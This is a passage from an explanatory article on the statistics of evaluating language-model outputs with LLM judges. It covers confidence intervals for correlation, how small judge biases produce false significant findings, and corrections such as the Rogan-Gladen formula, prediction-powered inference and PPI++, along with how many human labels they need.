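| 1 | 0.881 | 0.73 to 0.95 |

Each interval is about 0.2 wide, so the third decimal place means very little. The comparison between temperatures is more precise than these intervals suggest, because the judge scored the same responses at all three. The paper doesn't report how strongly the average scores at different temperatures correlated. If that correlation was 0.95, a change of about 0.05 in ρ would have been statistically significant. The test is decent evidence that raising the temperature didn't ruin the ranking, but it could easily have missed a loss of 0.03.

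The wide gaps between the three levels also made a large change unlikely. In the study's larger set of responses, the judge's average scores were −9.2 for rejecting responses, 6.0 for neutral ones and 9.5 for extremely sycophantic ones, on a scale from −10 to 10. At T = 1, averaging five runs reduces the noise in a response's score to about 0.45 points. That will almost never move a response from −9 to 6, although it may sometimes reorder a neutral response and a sycophantic one.

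A test on similarly sycophantic responses would need more items. If ρ were around 0.5 at both temperatures and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.95, detecting a difference of 0.05 in ρ with 80% power would take the 240 items given earlier.

### What a small p-value means

The sycophancy study also reports a ρ of 0.887 between the judge's scores and the intended levels across its larger set of responses, with p < 0.001. If the true correlation were zero, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur less than 0.1% of the time. Ruling out zero is a very easy test to pass, because almost any judge that understands the task will do better than random scoring.

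The ρ needed to reach p < 0.05 also falls as the sample grows, from about 0.36 with 30 items to 0.20 with 100 and 0.11 with 300. With 300 items, a ρ of only 0.2 would have a p-value of about 0.0005, even though the judge's ranking would be nearly useless for choosing between two responses.

P-values are no better for comparing judges. García‐Pérez gives the example of two correlations, each measured on 120 observations. A correlation of 0.180 is significantly different from zero and one of 0.179 is not, but that is no reason to conclude that the first is stronger.

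Bonett and Wright suggest reporting a confidence interval instead, because the hypothesis of zero correlation is often uninteresting. Researchers can then compare the interval's lower limit with the weakest correlation they would accept. If they need a true ρ of at least 0.7, the observed ρ has to be about 0.76 with 300 items, or 0.86 with 30. Xu and colleagues' judge meets this requirement on concept scores, even if each concept's six samples are counted as one.

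Whether a ρ of 0.86 is good enough depends on the size of the effect. On personality traits, one activation method's average concept score for the Gemma model fell from 3.16 at level 1 to 0.05 at level 3. Ordinary judging errors are very unlikely to explain a drop that large. But Gemma's overall results for prompting were 3.10 without examples and 3.12 with three examples. A small bias in the judge toward one style of output could reverse that order, and a ρ of 0.86 can't rule out such a bias.

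## A validated judge that produced a false finding

A judge that slightly favors one group of outputs can produce a statistically significant difference between groups that people rate about equally. Arawjo demonstrates this with 860 essays on four topics from ELLIPSE, a public collection of writing by US students learning English. Two trained raters scored each essay's language proficiency from 1 to 5, and their average scores for the four topics were nearly the same, between 3.06 and 3.15.

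The judge's score was the average of the scores from six models, each from a different company and run at temperature zero. To validate it, Arawjo picked 30 essays per topic at random and compared the judge's scores with the human ones. The judge passed both of the usual checks, with a Spearman's ρ of 0.68 and a weighted κ of 0.66, which counts as "substantial agreement" on a widely used scale.

Arawjo then tested whether scores differed between topics:

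| Scores analyzed | p-value |
|---|---|
| Judge's scores for all 860 essays | 0.0002 |
| Human scores for all 860 essays | 0.47 |
| Judge's scores, corrected using the 120 validation essays | 0.31 |

The judge's scores also differed significantly between topics in three of the six pairs. For example, it scored essays on distance learning 0.17 points lower than essays on positive attitudes (p = 0.0003). A researcher who had only the judge's scores and the validation results could easily have published this difference as a finding.

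The judge's main error was scoring essays about being busy 0.15 points too high on average. It also scored essays on distance learning 0.06 points too low. Such small biases hardly affect agreement on individual essays. If the judge's typical error is half a point, its average squared error is 0.25, and a bias of 0.15 contributes only 0.02 of that. But the bias matters much more for a topic's average. If scores within a topic have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 209 essays has a standard error of 0.035, so a bias of 0.15 is more than four standard errors.

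Arawjo chose these topics because their human scores were nearly equal. The demonstration therefore shows that a validated judge can produce a false finding, but not how often this happens.

Bias can also hide a real difference. Another of Arawjo's examples uses simulated data for an AI tool that gives feedback on practice job interviews. A new prompt improved the feedback by about 1.5 points out of 25 but also made it shorter. The judge favored longer feedback and found almost no difference (−0.08 points), even though its agreement with human scores was 0.83. Correcting for the bias gave an estimated improvement of 1.43 points, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 2.32.

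### Why false positives can peak at high agreement

A false positive is a significant result when no real difference exists, and at the usual 5% level it should occur in 5% of such tests. Arawjo simulated groups of equal quality and a judge that favored one of them, then varied the judge's bias and random noise. On a five-point scale, the false positive rate was highest when weighted κ was around 0.80 to 0.90, and it returned to 5% only above 0.99. On continuous scales, the rate rose steadily as the judge's correlation with human scores increased. Without the bias, the rate stayed near 5% throughout.

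A simple calculation shows why. Suppose two groups of 200 outputs are equally good, and human scores have a standard deviation of 1. The judge adds 0.2 points to every score in one group, plus some random noise to all scores:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Correlation with human scores | Standard error of the difference | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 29% |
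| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 43% |
| 0 | almost 1 | 0.10 | 52% |

Noise lowers the judge's correlation with human labels, but it also makes the same bias less likely to appear as a significant difference. Reducing noise can therefore raise the risk of a false finding. The risk falls again near perfect agreement, probably because scores are rounded to a five-point scale. For example, a judge with no noise that adds 0.2 to a true score of 3 still outputs 3.

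In Arawjo's simulations, a higher κ reduced the risk for pass/fail verdicts, because a judge that makes few errors has little room for bias. But even with a κ of 0.81, the false-positive rate could be about 37%.

This isn't a reason to prefer noisier judges. The peak appears when the bias stays fixed while the noise falls, and in practice a more accurate judge may well have less bias too. The judge's severity cancels out of the comparison if it is the same in each group, but a single agreement figure for all items can't show whether the severity differs between groups.

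### More outputs, same bias

Judging more outputs also reduces random error without reducing bias. Here is the same example with noise of 0.5 and different numbers of outputs:

| Outputs per group | Typical 95% interval for the difference | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.24 to 0.64 | 15% |
| 200 | −0.02 to 0.42 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 0.17 to 0.23 | almost 100% |

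The true difference is zero, but the interval narrows around 0.2. With 10,000 outputs per group, the result looks very precise but is still wrong.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, found the same problem in real data. They used two judges to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. For three of the six pairings of judge and comparison model, the interval based on the judge's raw verdicts missed the human win rate in all 1,000 random splits of the data. The splits overlapped heavily, so these 3,000 misses are not independent and amount to three badly biased estimates.

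### Correcting a pass rate

For pass/fail verdicts, researchers can correct the bias if they know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. The judge's pass rate combines good outputs that it correctly passes and bad ones that it wrongly passes:

judged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

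Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges.

Suppose a judge passes 70% of outputs and has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The estimated true pass rate is (0.7 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.5 / 0.7, or 71%. Out of 1,000 outputs, about 714 are good and 286 are bad. The judge wrongly fails 71 of the good ones and wrongly passes 57 of the bad ones, so its mistakes nearly cancel out in the pass rate.

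The judge's errors would not cancel for a weaker model. If only 30% of that model's outputs were good, the judge would pass 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41% of them. With the same sensitivity and specificity, a judge can therefore be almost unbiased on one model and overrate another by 11 points.

The standard error of the corrected rate depends on the number of judged outputs, n, and on the number of human labels behind each error rate:

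variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the judged rate, θ the corrected rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The human labels consist of m₁ good outputs and m₀ bad ones. With 100 of each, the standard errors in the example are:

| Judged outputs | Raw judged rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 points | 7.4 points |
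| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 4.0 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Unlimited | 0 points | 3.5 points |

Judging more outputs shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on the human labels, so a larger judged sample cannot bring the standard error below about 3.5 points.

Labelling by hand would work better here. If people labelled 200 random outputs, their estimate of the share that are good would have a standard error of √(0.714 × 0.286 / 200), or 3.2 points. The correction needs 100 bad outputs, and finding them would require labelling about 350 random ones. Those 350 labels alone would give a standard error of 2.4 points.

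Lee and colleagues' formulas imply that, with randomly chosen labels and unlimited judged outputs, this correction beats hand labelling only if the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, R², is above 0.5. In the example, R² is 0.48. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena data was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

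The correction can make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots using GPT-4.1's verdicts, with human labels for 10% of the data. The raw verdicts gave the correct order in 86% of random splits, but the corrected ones did so in only 46%, because the estimated error rates were so noisy. With labels for 40% of the data, the correction raised the share of splits with the correct order from 61% to 75%. When Gemini 3 Flash was the judge, the raw verdicts never gave the correct order, but the corrected ones did so in 37% of splits even with only 10% of the data labelled.

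### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, also works for numerical scores. It measures the average gap between human and judge scores on the labelled items and adds it to the judge's average:

estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled items + average of (human score − judge score) on the labelled items

Suppose a judge gives 2,000 unlabelled essays an average score of 3.60. On 100 other essays chosen at random, the judge's average is 3.55 and the human average is 3.30. The human average is 0.25 lower, so the corrected estimate for the 2,000 essays is 3.60 − 0.25 = 3.35.

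If essay scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 and the gaps between judge and human scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the corrected estimate is √(0.8²/2,000 + 0.5²/100) = 0.053. The 100 human scores alone would have a standard error of 0.080, and it would take about 227 human scores to match the corrected estimate. The judge helps because its gap from the human score varies less than the human scores do.

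If the judge is poor, the gaps can vary more than the human scores, and the correction then does worse than the human scores alone. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled items − judge's average on labelled items)

With λ = 1, this is the basic method, which gives 3.30 + (3.60 − 3.55) = 3.35. The judge's scores have no effect when λ = 0. PPI++ sets λ to minimize the estimated variance, so a poor judge gets little weight.

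Both versions also work for pass rates, and Chen and colleagues prove that with enough data they are more precise than the sensitivity and specificity correction whenever the judge is imperfect. These are the standard errors for the earlier pass/fail example, with 200 random human labels and unlimited judged outputs:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | 3.4 points |
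| Human labels alone | 3.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.5 points |
| PPI++ | 2.3 points |

The results on real votes are less encouraging. With 41 to 49 human labels per comparison, the 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 points wide for the sensitivity and specificity correction and 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++. The standard formula gives narrower intervals, 23 to 26 points wide, from the human labels alone. The judges agreed too weakly with the voters to add much, and choosing a weight from so few labels may have reduced precision somewhat.

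Researchers comparing groups need to estimate the gap separately in each one. Arawjo's free software package, evalstats, does this for nine common statistical tests. In the essay study, each topic's gap came from 30 essays. If the gaps within a topic have a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two topics' average gaps has a standard error of 0.13. The judge's 0.17-point difference could then easily be due to chance.

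The corrected p-value of 0.31 doesn't show that the topics are equal. Arawjo calculates that the corrected scores were as informative as 47 human scores per topic, which gives 80% power to detect a difference between two topics only if it is at least 0.58 standard deviations. The human scores for all 860 essays are better evidence that the topics are about equal.

### How many human labels a correction needs

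Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for planning a study, which simplifies to

1/n* = (1 − R²)/n + R²/N

Here N is the number of outputs that the judge scores, n is the number that people score too, and n* is the number of human scores that would give the same precision without a judge. Arawjo uses an equivalent formula. R² is the squared correlation between judge and human scores, using Pearson for averages and Spearman for rank-based tests.

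Suppose researchers want the precision of 200 human scores:

| Correlation | R² | Human scores needed with 2,000 judged outputs | With unlimited judged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.2 | 164 | 160 |
| 0.63 | 0.4 | 125 | 120 |
| 0.77 | 0.6 | 86 | 80 |
| 0.84 | 0.7 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.89 | 0.8 | 44 | 40 |

The number of human scores needed can't fall below n*(1 − R²), however many outputs the judge scores. With an R² of 0.7 and 2,000 judged outputs, it is only five above that minimum.

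Arawjo recommends an R² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to be worth using. In simulations, an R² of 0.4 made the human labels worth about 1.5 times as many. These thresholds are rules of thumb, and the savings also depend on the cost of human labels. With 30 labels and 300 judged outputs, an R² of 0.4 is worth about 17 extra labels. Labelling 17 more outputs by hand might be easier than building a judge, unless each label takes an hour of a doctor's time.

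The main risk in planning is overestimating R². Suppose researchers expect an R² of 0.7 and collect 65 human scores alongside 2,000 judged outputs. If R² is really 0.5, their result will be only as precise as one based on 126 human scores, rather than the 200 they expected. A small pilot study can easily be wrong by this much, since an estimate of 0.7 from 30 items has a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.9. Kim recommends planning for a low R² or checking a range of values.

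If the judge is much better on some kinds of output than others, people should label more of the kinds it handles poorly. In Kim's example, a judge scores 500 outputs of one kind with an R² of 0.8 and 500 of another with an R² of 0.3. Labelling 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second is as good as 200 human scores. Splitting the labels evenly would take about 101 instead of 94, a small difference.

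Arawjo advises at least 30 human labels per group, and evalstats does not apply a correction with fewer than 15. Perfect agreement on a small set can also mislead, because the correction then assumes the judge makes no errors. A judge that is wrong 5% of the time has a 21% chance of agreeing with people on all 30 items. Arawjo suggests adding two artificial disagreements per group, one in each direction, to allow for some error.

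### Random labels and stable error rates

Prediction-powered inference requires researchers to choose the labelled items at random from the outputs they want to evaluate. If they label only short essays because those are quicker to read, the correction will not account for any bias on long ones.

Reusing labels from an older dataset can cause a similar problem. Suppose the judge from the pass/fail example evaluates a model whose outputs are good 80% of the time. The judge passes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% of them. In the old dataset, 50% of outputs were good and the judge passed 55%. Prediction-powered inference would subtract that 5-point gap and estimate 71%. The sensitivity and specificity correction would give the true rate, (0.76 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 80%.

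This is Lee and colleagues' main argument for their method, but it works only if sensitivity and specificity are the same in both datasets. They acknowledge that length or style could change them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly the method can fail when they differ between models. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge:

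| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, shared by both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, separate for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate for each model | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction made the error much worse because it applies the same sensitivity and specificity to both models, which divides the raw difference by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). This can enlarge a difference but never reverse it, so it can't fix a comparison in which the judge scores the wrong model higher. Using separate error rates for each model avoids this problem, but the judge graded Gemma's answers so poorly that the resulting interval was useless. PPI++ got the direction right, but its interval still excluded the true lead.

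Fiedler recommends estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model and checking whether they differ before sharing them, but passing this check isn't enough. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the judge's overall accuracy on them did not differ significantly in this check. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

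### When the human labels are wrong

All these corrections treat the human labels as correct, so they can't remove a bias that the labelers share with the judge. If both overrate confident answers, those answers will still score too high after correction.

Random human errors matter less for average scores, because errors that are too high and too low cancel out, but they do distort pass rates. Suppose 90% of outputs are good and people mislabel 10% of both good and bad ones. They will call 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of outputs good. A correction based on a random sample of their labels will then adjust the judge's pass rate toward 82% rather than the true 90%, however many labels they provide.

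Noisy labels also lower R², which makes the judge less useful. In the managerial study, the judge's expected correlation with a single manager was only 0.33, which gives an R² of 0.11. If one manager scored each response, the judge would reduce the number of human scores needed by at most 11%. Averaging several managers' scores would raise R², but each labelled response would then need several scores. Kim's formula doesn't account for unreliable raters. Arawjo advises against using LLM judges where people can't reach a consensus.
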